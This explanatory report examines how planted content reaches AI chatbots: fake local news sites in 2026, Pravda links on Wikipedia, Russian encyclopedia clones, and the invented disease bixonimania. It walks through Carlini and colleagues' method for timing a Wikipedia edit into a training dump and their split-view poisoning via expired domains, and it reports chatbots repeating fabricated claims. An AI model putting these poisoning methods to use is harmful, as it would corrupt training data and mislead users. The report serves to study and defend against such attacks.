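The same 11 answers also weaken the evidence that chatbots handle leading questions better than neutral ones. The chatbots did slightly better when a question assumed the falsehood (4.2 percent) than when it was neutral (7.2 percent). Hovhannisyan and colleagues suggest that models detect an openly false premise more easily. They may be right, but the difference amounts to about five answers, and without the question about artists the neutral rate would have been below 1 percent.

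Results varied more between models than between different wordings of ordinary questions. Across all three kinds of prompt, Gemini produced propaganda in 36 percent of its answers, Grok in 19.8 percent, ChatGPT in 15.6 percent and Claude in 14.6 percent. Claude accounted for 18 of the 25 refusals, and Grok never refused. These were the free versions, which most people use but are not the companies' strongest models.

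### Imitation local news in the 2026 midterms

American politics tested the data-void explanation in the autumn of 2026. Many parts of the United States have little local reporting left. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* cites a 2025 count by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school that found 213 counties with no local news outlet and another 1,524 with only one. If data voids explain what chatbots cite, someone who published pages about local candidates should have been able to get those pages into chatbots' answers quickly, without millions of articles.

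On 15 September an unknown operator set up 37 websites, registering all but one of them within eight minutes. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, described itself as reporting on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the candidate Sean McCann. NPR published its findings on the network on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes them in detail.

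NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers. When NPR asked which House candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, credited the candidate with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon. It also cited one of the network's sites for each of five city council candidates in Michigan.

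The network's purpose is much clearer than that of the Pravda sites. Its pages explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, and many articles were written as questions and answers, which closely match what a user might type into a chatbot. Every site also had an "llms.txt" file, a plain-text list of its articles for language models to read. Most websites don't have this file, and no human visitor would look for it.

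The sites were only five weeks old, so ChatGPT very likely found them through search rather than in its training data. These few dozen new sites appeared in half of the answers, while the Pravda network, after years of publishing, had appeared in 8 percent of the answers that Alyukov's team collected. The two tests used different questions and different versions of ChatGPT, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, a source seems more likely to appear in an answer if it has the only page that matches the question than if it has millions of pages.

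This supports the data-void explanation but changes its implication. Alyukov's team offered data voids as an alternative explanation to manipulation and suggested that concern should shift from foreign actors to gaps in reliable information. Michigan had both. The lack of neutral reporting on McCann's affordability plan made the Beacon a useful source for ChatGPT, and somebody had created the Beacon to exploit that gap.

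A chatbot also does not have to cite whatever it finds in a void. In NPR's test, Gemini never cited the network and declined to answer seven of the questions, although Alyukov's team write that chatbots are "forced to retrieve less reputable content" when nothing better exists. The sites did not appear on the first page of Google's search results either. At least one of them had ranked there in early October, above the election reference site Ballotpedia, before Google detected a violation of its policies and acted. Gemini may have benefited from that clean-up, since Google says that its AI features rely on its search rankings.

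OpenAI told NPR that it acts when people report problems. NPR then asked ChatGPT one of its questions five more times. All five answers cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, but only some repeated the praise for McCann's plan.

NPR ran each of its original questions only once, and it chose subjects that the network covered. It also had no comparison group of well-reported races, which a proper test of the data-void explanation would need. It did find that these pages could appear in answers quickly and often if a user asked the right question.

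### Older partisan sites, and ordinary mistakes

The operator of the 37 sites was copying an established practice. Americans call partisan websites that pose as local newspapers "pink slime". In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots questions about six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer described a site it cited as partisan. ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 percent.

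Gemini cited these sites in 41.7 percent of its answers, so its clean record in NPR's October test does not mean it can recognise imitation newspapers in general. It probably recognises a batch of sites registered in eight minutes more easily than older publications.

The analysts asked about candidates and issues that the sites had covered, according to their article, reprinted in SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). Nearly half of the answers cited a partisan site, but as with NPR's test, that share applies to the questions asked, not to all questions about the election. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension that labels news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

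Most of these sites deceive readers about who is speaking rather than publish outright falsehoods. The Kalamazoo Beacon may have described McCann's policies accurately, and a fact-checker who examined the claims one by one might find nothing to correct. A chatbot makes the deception worse by turning a campaign's account of its candidate into what reads like a neutral summary.

Chatbots also get local politics wrong when no one has planted false information. The think tank Demos asked AI services about three constituencies before the 2026 Scottish election and found misinformation in 34 percent of the answers, including invented scandals and wrong election dates, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in an American test by Forum AI, nearly 36 percent of answers about elections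 contained at least one factual error. Both figures are close to NewsGuard's 33 percent for the Pravda network, although neither audit set out to measure planted content. A wrong answer on a subject that propagandists have written about is therefore weak evidence that they caused the error, unless the answer cites them or repeats a detail that only they published.

None of these audits studied voters. In a February 2026 survey, 13 percent of American adults said they got news from chatbots. That indicates how many people might see such an answer, but nobody knows how many did, though the AI companies could find out from their own records. The closest thing to a measured effect comes from a pink-slime network, which claims in its own case studies that a $49,000 advertising campaign in 12 Iowa counties produced about 3,300 extra votes, or one for every $15. The network has a reason to exaggerate,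 and its claim is about advertisements people saw directly, not chatbot answers.

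## Edits to Wikipedia and imitation encyclopedias

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually remove bad edits soon. But a false statement can outlast its removal if somebody copies the page first. In 2009, newspapers printed a quotation that a student had invented and attributed to the composer Maurice Jarre on Wikipedia. In 2023, researchers showed that an attacker could time an edit so that it entered the copies of Wikipedia used to train AI models, although they knew of no real attack on a dataset of that size. Leaked documents from 2026 describe a Russian company's plan to run its own imitation encyclopedias. Reporters found three sites that fit the plan, but no evidence that any AI system had cited one.

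### An invented quotation in the obituaries

Jarre, a French film composer, died on 28 March 2009. Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, saw the news on television and added a made-up quotation to Jarre's Wikipedia entry. According to *In the news* (2009) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, the quotation began "One could say my life itself has been one long soundtrack" and ended with a waltz that only the dying composer would hear. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Fitzgerald was doing a class experiment to show "that journalists use Wikipedia as a primary source".

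Fitzgerald invented and posted the quotation in less than 15 minutes, according to an AP story in Asharq Al-Awsat. He designed it to appeal to obituary writers without distorting Jarre's life. He gave no source and expected newspapers to avoid it for that reason, but it appeared in The Guardian, The Independent, the website of BBC Music Magazine and newspapers in India and Australia, according to The Register (2009). The Guardian opened its obituary with the quotation.

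Wikipedia's volunteers did better than the journalists. According to Newser's *Obit Editors Fall for Fake Wikipedia Quote* (2009), they repeatedly caught the unsourced quotation, which implies that somebody kept putting it back. But they could remove it only from Wikipedia, and the obituary writers had already copied it.

No newspaper had discovered the hoax when Fitzgerald revealed it to them about five weeks later. The Guardian printed a correction, and BBC Music Magazine and the Daily Mail removed the quotation from their websites. It was still on dozens of other sites when Carbery reported the story for The Irish Times in *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries*. Walmart had disowned its fake press release within hours, but the person supposedly quoted here was dead and could not deny having said it.

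### How a false claim acquires a source

A newspaper that copies an error from Wikipedia can also make it harder to remove there. Wikipedia's editors ask for a published source for anything doubtful. Suppose somebody adds a false claim without a source, and a newspaper prints it without saying where it came from. An editor who later looks for a source will find the newspaper article and cite it, and readers who check the citation will see the claim confirmed. Editors call this "citogenesis", a word from a 2011 xkcd comic strip.

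By 31 March, an editor searching for the Jarre quotation would have found it at the top of a Guardian obituary, a better source than many Wikipedia entries have. The editor could then have cited the obituary on Wikipedia as evidence that the quotation was real. There is no sign that anyone did this before Fitzgerald confessed, but if a hoaxer kept quiet, editors would have years in which to do it.

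Wikipedia keeps the evidence needed to break such a loop. Its edit history records when every sentence first appeared, and Carbery could still see there that the quotation had been added from a computer in Dublin. If a claim appeared on Wikipedia before any of its supposed sources were published, those sources may well have taken it from Wikipedia. An AI search tool that fetches only the current page and a few obituaries would miss this evidence.

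### Links to the Pravda network

False material can also have a citation when it is first added to Wikipedia. DFRLab and CheckFirst used Wikipedia's programming interface (API) to find articles that linked to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that republish state media in bulk. In March 2025 DFRLab reported 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of the links, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. The French edition and the edition in Bashkir, a minority language in Russia, had 28 each.

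These numbers are small relative to Wikipedia's size. The Russian edition alone has more than two million articles (Kolomychenko, 2026, *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”*), so fewer than one in 2,000 of them contained such a link.

DFRLab suggests that the links served a strategy of shaping the historical record as events unfolded, but much of its evidence fits at least as well with editors citing the sites as ordinary news sources. The most frequently linked site was Crimea News, the oldest in the network, which an editor could easily have taken for a regional news site before researchers exposed the network in 2024. The Ukrainian articles often list Russian military losses and call the war an invasion, which a Russian propagandist would be unlikely to do. Their editors may have needed a page to cite for a local report and found one on the aggregator. Linking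 sped up after February 2022, but editors were presumably also writing more about the war by then.

Even links added innocently can help the network by making its sites look like accepted sources. An editor who would reject an article from RT may not recognise a copy of it under another name. Links to the network also appear well beyond Wikipedia. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found pages on 919 websites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Just over 80 percent of the citations it reviewed treated the articles as credible, and fewer than 5 percent properly explained that they belonged to a Russia-aligned operation.

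Neither DFRLab nor its partner reports who added the Wikipedia links, how many supported a false claim or what editors did about them. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* calls on the Wikimedia Foundation, the American organisation behind Wikipedia, to take "adequate measures". Editors can already deprecate a source, which discourages its use but allows exceptions, or blacklist it, which makes the software reject any edit that links to it. Editors usually reserve blacklisting for spam, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. A network could also evade either restriction by regularly opening new sites.

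Counting links also misses edits that distort an article without citing a suspicious site. The Record describes an earlier study of suspicious edits about the war in Ukraine, which found only 16 links to state media. The researchers acknowledged that counting links was probably not the best way to find bad edits, so they read each edit instead. They found edits that cast doubt on pro-Western accounts, made Kremlin accounts look more objective, or inserted Kremlin quotations and press releases.

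It is unclear whether the Pravda links have affected any AI system. DFRLab asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the network's content, and none of the answers included a warning that it came from an influence operation. But chatbots can find the network through ordinary web search, and the test did not show that they had reached it through Wikipedia. A Wikipedia link to an article also does not add that article to a training set. A model trained on the Wikipedia page learns the sentence that the footnote supports, and that sentence may be true.

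### An edit timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site. Instead, it publishes complete copies of the encyclopedia, called dumps, which anyone can download and AI developers use for training. Wikipedia supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, Google's influential 2018 language model, but only 1.5 percent of the Pile, a later and much larger dataset.

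Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker could get a false edit into a dump even if editors soon reverted it. They call this frontrunning. The English dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. An attacker could therefore predict when an article's turn would come:

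1. The attacker works out when the previous dump copied the article. Wikipedia doesn't publish this time, but the edit history gives it away. If the dump includes an edit from 9.10 and lacks one from 9.40, the program copied the article between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles on the list narrow the interval further.
2. The attacker subtracts the time at which that dump started. The result is how far into a dump the article comes, which changes little from one dump to the next.
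3. When a new dump starts, which Wikimedia announces live, the attacker adds this interval to the starting time.
4. The attacker makes the edit shortly before the predicted moment.

Suppose the dump of 1 June starts at midnight and copies an article at 9.20 a.m. The next dump starts at 2 a.m. on 20 June, so the attacker expects it to copy the article at about 11.20. The attacker inserts a false sentence at 10.20, leaving an hour for error. The program copies the article at 11.05, and an editor removes the sentence at noon. Visitors to Wikipedia could read the sentence for only an hour and forty minutes, but it stays in the dump of 20 June permanently. The attack would have failed if an editor had removed the sentence by 11.00, or if the attacker had waited until 11.10.

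Fitzgerald's hoax worked in much the same way. Obituary writers turn to the same page within a day or two of a death, so the student also knew roughly when they would copy from it.

### How much of Wikipedia could an attacker reach?

Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5 percent of English articles were open to this attack. They reconstructed when the last dump had copied an article with an average error of at most 27 minutes, and their prediction for the next dump was usually right to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore time an edit to within about an hour, and about 32 percent of the reverted edits they studied had lasted longer than that. The 6.5 percent estimate is lower because they counted an attack as successful only if the edit was made before the earliest time the program could have copied the article and was still there at the latest.

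Anyone who tried to rewrite the estimated 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would soon run into edit limits and bans on IP addresses. But an attacker targeting a single article might do better than the estimate suggests, since it assumes only one attempt per article. Restoring the false sentence after each revert would give the attacker several chances.

The researchers made no edits themselves because they thought it would be unethical. To learn how long bad edits last, they searched 18 months of Wikipedia's history for comments that editors typically leave when they undo an edit. This method counts honest mistakes and ordinary quarrels along with sabotage. It also misses any falsehood that nobody noticed, which could get into a dump without special timing.

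Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 were more vulnerable than English. The estimated share of vulnerable articles ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so an attacker can more accurately predict when an article will be copied. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

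### New pictures at old addresses

Carlini and colleagues also described split-view poisoning, an attack on datasets of captioned pictures. These datasets are often too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can buy it and put another picture at the old address. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets a different picture from the one the maintainer saw, under the original caption.

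For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. COYO-700M was exposed from the day of its release, because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some of the domains on its list had already expired.

The researchers tested whether anyone still downloaded such datasets by buying six expired domains from each of ten datasets. They logged the requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack, but the only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

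### What the maintainers changed

The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six of the datasets now include a hash for each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Users who turn on the check can discard every picture that has changed.

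Rejecting every picture that has changed would mostly reject innocent changes. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites had probably resized or compressed most of the others. A user who accepted only exact matches would lose 1.8 million pictures to keep out a few fakes, or possibly none. Three datasets published after the researchers first released their paper still came without hashes.

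Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the dumps. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would no longer know when to edit an article. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so about 90 percent of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random moment. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each dump for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the dumps.

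AI developers could also protect themselves without waiting for Wikipedia to act. They could compare each dump with the next and leave out any sentence that has disappeared, since an editor probably removed it. This would delay the use of each dump by a few weeks, which hardly matters when training a model takes several months. Like the other defences, it would miss false sentences that no editor removed.

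### The Social Design Agency's encyclopedias

Anyone who plants false edits on Wikipedia has to get them past its editors. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for its influence operations, planned to avoid those editors by running its own encyclopedias. The plans were leaked, apparently by hackers, according to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*.

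The leaked file "Projects 2026" lists eight projects, including two "self-populating knowledge bases", one for Germany and one for Armenia. An English translation, *Projects 2026*, is on a blog named after the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky. The blog warns that the figures are the agency's own and that nobody has independently verified them.

| | Germany | Armenia |
|---|---|---|
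| Pages the agency claims to have in the database | Over 200,000 | Over 50,000 |
| Target per month: articles edited | 100 | 100 |
| Target per month: illustrations | 100 | 100 |
| Target per month: acts of search-engine promotion | 200 | 200 |
| Target per month: acts of "training" six AI platforms | 500 | 500 |

The figures count pages, not websites. CivilNet's summary of the leak, which mentions tens of thousands of clone websites, may have confused the two.

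At 100 articles a month, the agency would alter 1,200 pages of the German encyclopedia in a year, or 0.6 percent. Nearly everything else would be unedited and, if it came from Wikipedia, mostly accurate, which would make the site hard to expose. A sceptical reader who checked 50 random pages would have about a three-in-four chance of finding none that the agency had altered.

The file doesn't explain what "training" means, and outsiders can't train ChatGPT or Gemini. The term most likely means that employees would paste links to the edited articles into chatbots and ask about them. This would achieve little, because a page shown to a chatbot in one conversation doesn't normally affect its answers to other people. An AI company might later use some of the conversations as training data, but 500 a month, or about 80 for each platform, would be a tiny share.

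The search-engine promotion is a more plausible way to influence chatbots. The file proposes to use "behavioral factors", which in search marketing usually means faking visits and clicks so that a page looks popular. A page that rose in search results this way could also end up in chatbots' answers.

### What reporters could confirm

Delfi Estonia, a news site, obtained the files and shared them with other newsrooms. In *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) caution that many files have no clear author and may have come from the SDA, Russia's presidential administration or elsewhere. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, an investigation for Bloomberg, Baker and Bengani (2026) report that European officials and researchers believed the files were genuine. Some of the files resembled SDA documents that the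 US Justice Department and European media had published in 2024.

Screenshots in the leak showed 42 websites in the operation's publishing system. Baker and Bengani also found evidence of these sites outside the leaked files, in old Domain Name System records, which link website names to internet addresses. All 42 had existed, and almost all had used the same Russian address. This is good evidence that the operation was real, but not all 42 sites were encyclopedias.

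For Armenia, the reporters found three sites, Spyurk, Sevan and Khachkar, with pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. All three shared an internet address and dated from January 2026. Spyurk's article on the Armenian diaspora appears to have dropped Wikipedia's references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. A separate SDA proposal had called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and Spyurk's host had an office there. News sites run by a group working with the SDA credited Spyurk for pictures that were available elsewhere, perhaps to make it look like an established source. Together, these details are strong circumstantial evidence that the sites belonged to the project, but they do not confirm the figure of 50,000 pages.

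The same proposal, dated 14 April, described a site "cloned" from Wikipedia that would include invented crimes by a leading politician. Editors would watch which pages attracted the most readers and insert their messages there. The agency hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months, a deadline more than a month after Armenia's election on 7 June. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won the election decisively, and the hosting company suspended the three sites on 9 June. Nobody has measured whether the encyclopedias influenced any voters.

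Less is known about the German encyclopedia, which the file doesn't name and no reporter has publicly identified. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has said only that it knows of the leak and is assessing it, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*. The 200,000 pages may exist, but the only evidence for them is a claim by the agency hired to produce them, which had an interest in impressing the officials who paid for the work.

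### Has an AI system cited one of the clones?

Nobody has reported a case. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because nobody appears to have tested chatbots on the Armenian sites while they were online, and researchers can't look for citations of a German site whose name they don't know.

The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless describes the campaign as "directly influencing AI outputs and public perception across multiple countries". Baker and Bengani reported only plans to do this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, marks the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to take it as its official view. But a reader who sees only the organisation's name could easily repeat the AI-generated claim as an official finding.

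Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that such clones could succeed. He told Bloomberg that Wikipedia is easy to copy, but that a copy without many editors soon goes out of date. This is a good argument about human readers, but a chatbot can cite a site that is neither popular nor current. ChatGPT cited the imitation local newspapers in Michigan when they were five weeks old.

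The bigger obstacle for a clone is competition from Wikipedia itself, since the original article usually ranks near the top of the search results. The Michigan sites had little competition. A clone has an advantage only where it contains something Wikipedia lacks, such as false claims that a politician committed crimes. The other 50,000 pages only help make those claims look genuine, and a single page on a fake news site might work just as well.

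Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that smaller languages may be at greater risk because AI companies have fewer specialists who can recognise manipulative sources in those languages. That is plausible, but the pages Bloomberg found were in Russian, and the Russian Wikipedia is one of the site's most popular editions.

### Russia's open rivals to Wikipedia

Russia also has encyclopedias that are openly its own. Runiversalis, launched in 2022, used Wikipedia's software but had member-only pages and restrictive content rules, according to DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin Wikipedia alternative off to a rough start* (2022). Ruwiki, launched in 2023, copied Wikipedia's articles and changed the ones that mattered to the Kremlin. It now calls the 2022 Bucha massacre a "provocation". Baker and Bengani count Ruwiki as a success, while Kolomychenko, writing for the Carnegie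 Endowment, says Russia has failed to develop a viable alternative to Wikipedia. They seem to be judging different things, since Ruwiki has expanded into other languages but Wikipedia still has about 45 million monthly users in Russia.

The Russian government has therefore kept trying to influence Wikipedia itself. Early in the full-scale war, Wikipedia users noticed many edits from the internet addresses of Russian state agencies. Kolomychenko argues that the government has never blocked the site because it wants to keep editing it. Wikipedia doesn't let people edit through a VPN, so after a block, Russians, including the state's own editors, could still find ways to read the site but could no longer change it.

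That restraint may be ending, as Russian prosecutors warned the Wikimedia Foundation on 19 November 2026 that they could declare it an "undesirable organization", which would expose Wikipedia's authors and editors to criminal charges. The Russian edition depends on an active core of about 17,000 people. If many of those in Russia stopped editing out of fear, false edits would probably stay up longer, and more of them would reach the dumps.

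## An invented disease in the research literature

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, so false papers can appear there. In spring 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, used one to plant bixonimania, a disease she and her team had made up. Chatbots soon described it as real, and in November a paper in a medical journal did the same. The journal retracted that paper in March 2026, after the science journal Nature asked about it. In February 2026, a BBC journalist got chatbots to repeat a different made-up claim within a day, using one page on a personal website.

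### Two blog posts and two preprints

Osmanovic Thunström teaches medical students, and few of them knew where language models get their information. She told Scientific American in an interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted a case that would leave "breadcrumbs" from the first mention of a disease to a chatbot's answer. She invented a researcher and a university, because universities rank highly as sources, and mentioned the disease in several places to make it look established.

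The first of two blog posts appeared on 16 March 2024 on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Two papers on the server Preprints.org followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), which went online on 26 April, describes a pink discolouration of the eyelids that is linked to blue light and affects about 1 in 90,000 people. It reports that software can detect the condition with 92 percent accuracy, then adds that this is impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise and says its funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery".

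*Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May, two days after its submission. It reports a trial in which "made-up individuals" sat under a blue lamp for up to 12 hours a day, and those with skin types Q and Z reacted most strongly. The real scale runs from I to VI. Both papers list Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates as "lying loser", as lead author.

Some clues were scientific. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. "-mania" is a psychiatric suffix, so an eye doctor should have found the name odd.

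Anyone who read either paper through would have noticed the jokes, but the abstract of the first contains none. An AI system that fetches only a few passages from a document could have received the abstract without the admission further down. The jokes are therefore a good test of whether somebody read the whole paper, but a weaker test of whether a model can recognise nonsense, because nobody knows which passages the chatbots received.

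The first paper also cites a Medium page published under the name "Bixonimania Research Foundation" and labels it a "Fictional Reference". To a reader who missed the label, the blog and the paper would have seemed to support each other, though the same team wrote both.

### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker described the experiment in Nature on 7 April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which summarises his report, three chatbots were already discussing the disease in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot wrote that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

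Gemini also advised people to see an ophthalmologist, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org. The article also reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, told one user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disease. That number is consistent with the first preprint's rate of 1 in 90,000, which works out to about 90,000 of the world's roughly 8.1 billion people. Perplexity had probably found that preprint or a page that repeated its figure.

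Some of the answers came from questions that named bixonimania, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Copilot's "indeed" suggests that the user had brought up the name. Answers to questions that named the disease show that a chatbot will present a fake disease as real. But a person with sore eyes has no reason to type a newly invented word, so only an answer to a question about symptoms could introduce the disease to an unsuspecting user.

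Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described red or pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled out other symptoms and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. The chatbot then offered several other conditions, including hyperpigmentation, before it mentioned bixonimania.

A real patient could follow the same path, since many people with sore eyes spend all day at a screen. But a question that combines discoloured eyelids with blue light already contains most of the fake disease's definition, so it leads into a data void.

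The reports quote individual answers and give no success rate. The full headline of the Nurse.org article says that ChatGPT "Diagnosed It to Thousands", but the article gives no evidence for that number. It says that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, but hardly any of them can have asked about pink eyelids and blue light. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated, says that the chatbots misled users, but nobody appears to have identified a user who was misled.

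### Training data, live search or a guess?

In April 2024, the chatbots probably found the pages through live search, as with the imitation local newspapers in Michigan. Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through training on Common Crawl, but that is a poor explanation for the April answers because the disease's name was only a few weeks old.

The first preprint went online on 26 April, so any answer from earlier that month must have drawn on the blog posts, if it drew on planted material at all. The second preprint appeared too late to have influenced any of the April answers. Later answers could have come from training data, search or both, and the experiment could not show which.

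A chatbot may also have just accepted the question's premise. Copilot called the disease intriguing and rare, which a model could say of any unfamiliar disease without a source. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it drew on a source, unless the user mentioned blue light first.

Nobody appears to have run two comparisons that would help explain the chatbots' answers. The team could have asked the same questions with web search switched off, to isolate what the model had learned in training. It could also have asked about a second invented disease that nobody had written about. If chatbots described that one as real just as often, the blog posts and preprints would have had little to do with the answers.

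There is some evidence that the scientific format matters. The Nurse.org article describes a separate study in which 20 language models repeated and embellished false medical claims more often when the text looked like a clinical paper or hospital discharge note than when it looked like a social media post. Still, Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that chatbots picked up even the blog posts.

### How the disease got into a medical journal

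The preprints had a clearer effect on human readers, who can more respectably cite a preprint than a blog post in a scientific paper. On 27 November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by three dermatologists at a medical institute in India. It covered 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, cited the second preprint, and said that further research on the mechanism was under way.

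Banchhor and colleagues mentioned bixonimania in one sentence, while discussing their finding that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time at screens. Their measurements didn't depend on the disease. But a reader who searched for it after November 2024 could find it in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made language models treat it as more credible. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the models' answers before and after the paper appeared. The process resembles citogenesis on Wikipedia, where a source repeats an article's false claim and is then cited as evidence for it.

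The reference doesn't show whether an AI tool supplied it. It gives the preprint's title, authors and web address correctly, but so would a reference found through an ordinary search for blue light and eyelid pigmentation. The dermatologists almost certainly hadn't read the preprint carefully, but researchers were citing papers they hadn't read long before chatbots existed. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, suggests that some researchers are using AI to find references without reading them, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, states as fact that researchers relying on AI output spread the disease.

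AI leaves a different kind of false reference in scientific papers. According to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier audit by the same team flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in openly available biomedical papers. These had plausible titles and author names, but their identifiers led to unrelated papers. In one paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

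A journal can catch that kind of fabrication with software that looks up every reference. The software would have passed a citation of the bixonimania preprint, because the preprint existed and its address worked. A reviewer or editor would have had to open the preprint and read as far as the words "made-up individuals" to catch the problem.

### The retraction, and how newer models answer

Cureus retracted the study on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. According to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the journal acted promptly once Nature contacted it, and its notice cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, credited to the fictional Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April, three days after Nature's report and almost two years after posting it.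 It has also taken down the first. A model trained in those two years may still have learned from either paper.

In March 2026, before the report came out, ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania "is probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Asked again a few days later, it said the disease was real. The first answer was rather good, since there was no prominent debunking to find yet, but the reversal shows that a single answer proves little. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. That may be true on average, but it doesn't explain the reversal.

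After Nature's report, several AI systems began to give corrected answers, but they may not have become better at spotting fakes. A chatbot with web search can now find the Nature article and a Wikipedia entry that calls the disease invented. *Quo Vadis?* judges that such problems have become smaller in recent models but have by no means disappeared. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of newer models on bixonimania, and because of the publicity, a fair test would now need a new fake disease that nobody had exposed.

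### Was it right to plant the papers?

Planting another disease would raise the ethical problem again. Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. The team chose a mild disease, and Gemini's advice to see an ophthalmologist would not have harmed a patient with sore eyes.

The first preprint was riskier because it claims that bixonimania is easily mistaken for conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks. Someone with a real eye infection who got this advice from a chatbot might have delayed treatment. The three dermatologists also lost a study of 250 real patients. They were responsible for their references, but they hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

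Reuther asks whether the preprints should have stayed online. The case for removing them early seems strong, because the team had its main result about chatbots within weeks. Leaving them up led to the Cureus citation, which may be the most important finding, but it also prolonged the risk to anyone asking about their eyes. Carlini's team avoided this problem by making no false edits to Wikipedia, but they could work from old edit histories, and Osmanovic Thunström had no comparable record. A fixed withdrawal date would have been a reasonable compromise.

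### A hot-dog championship that never happened

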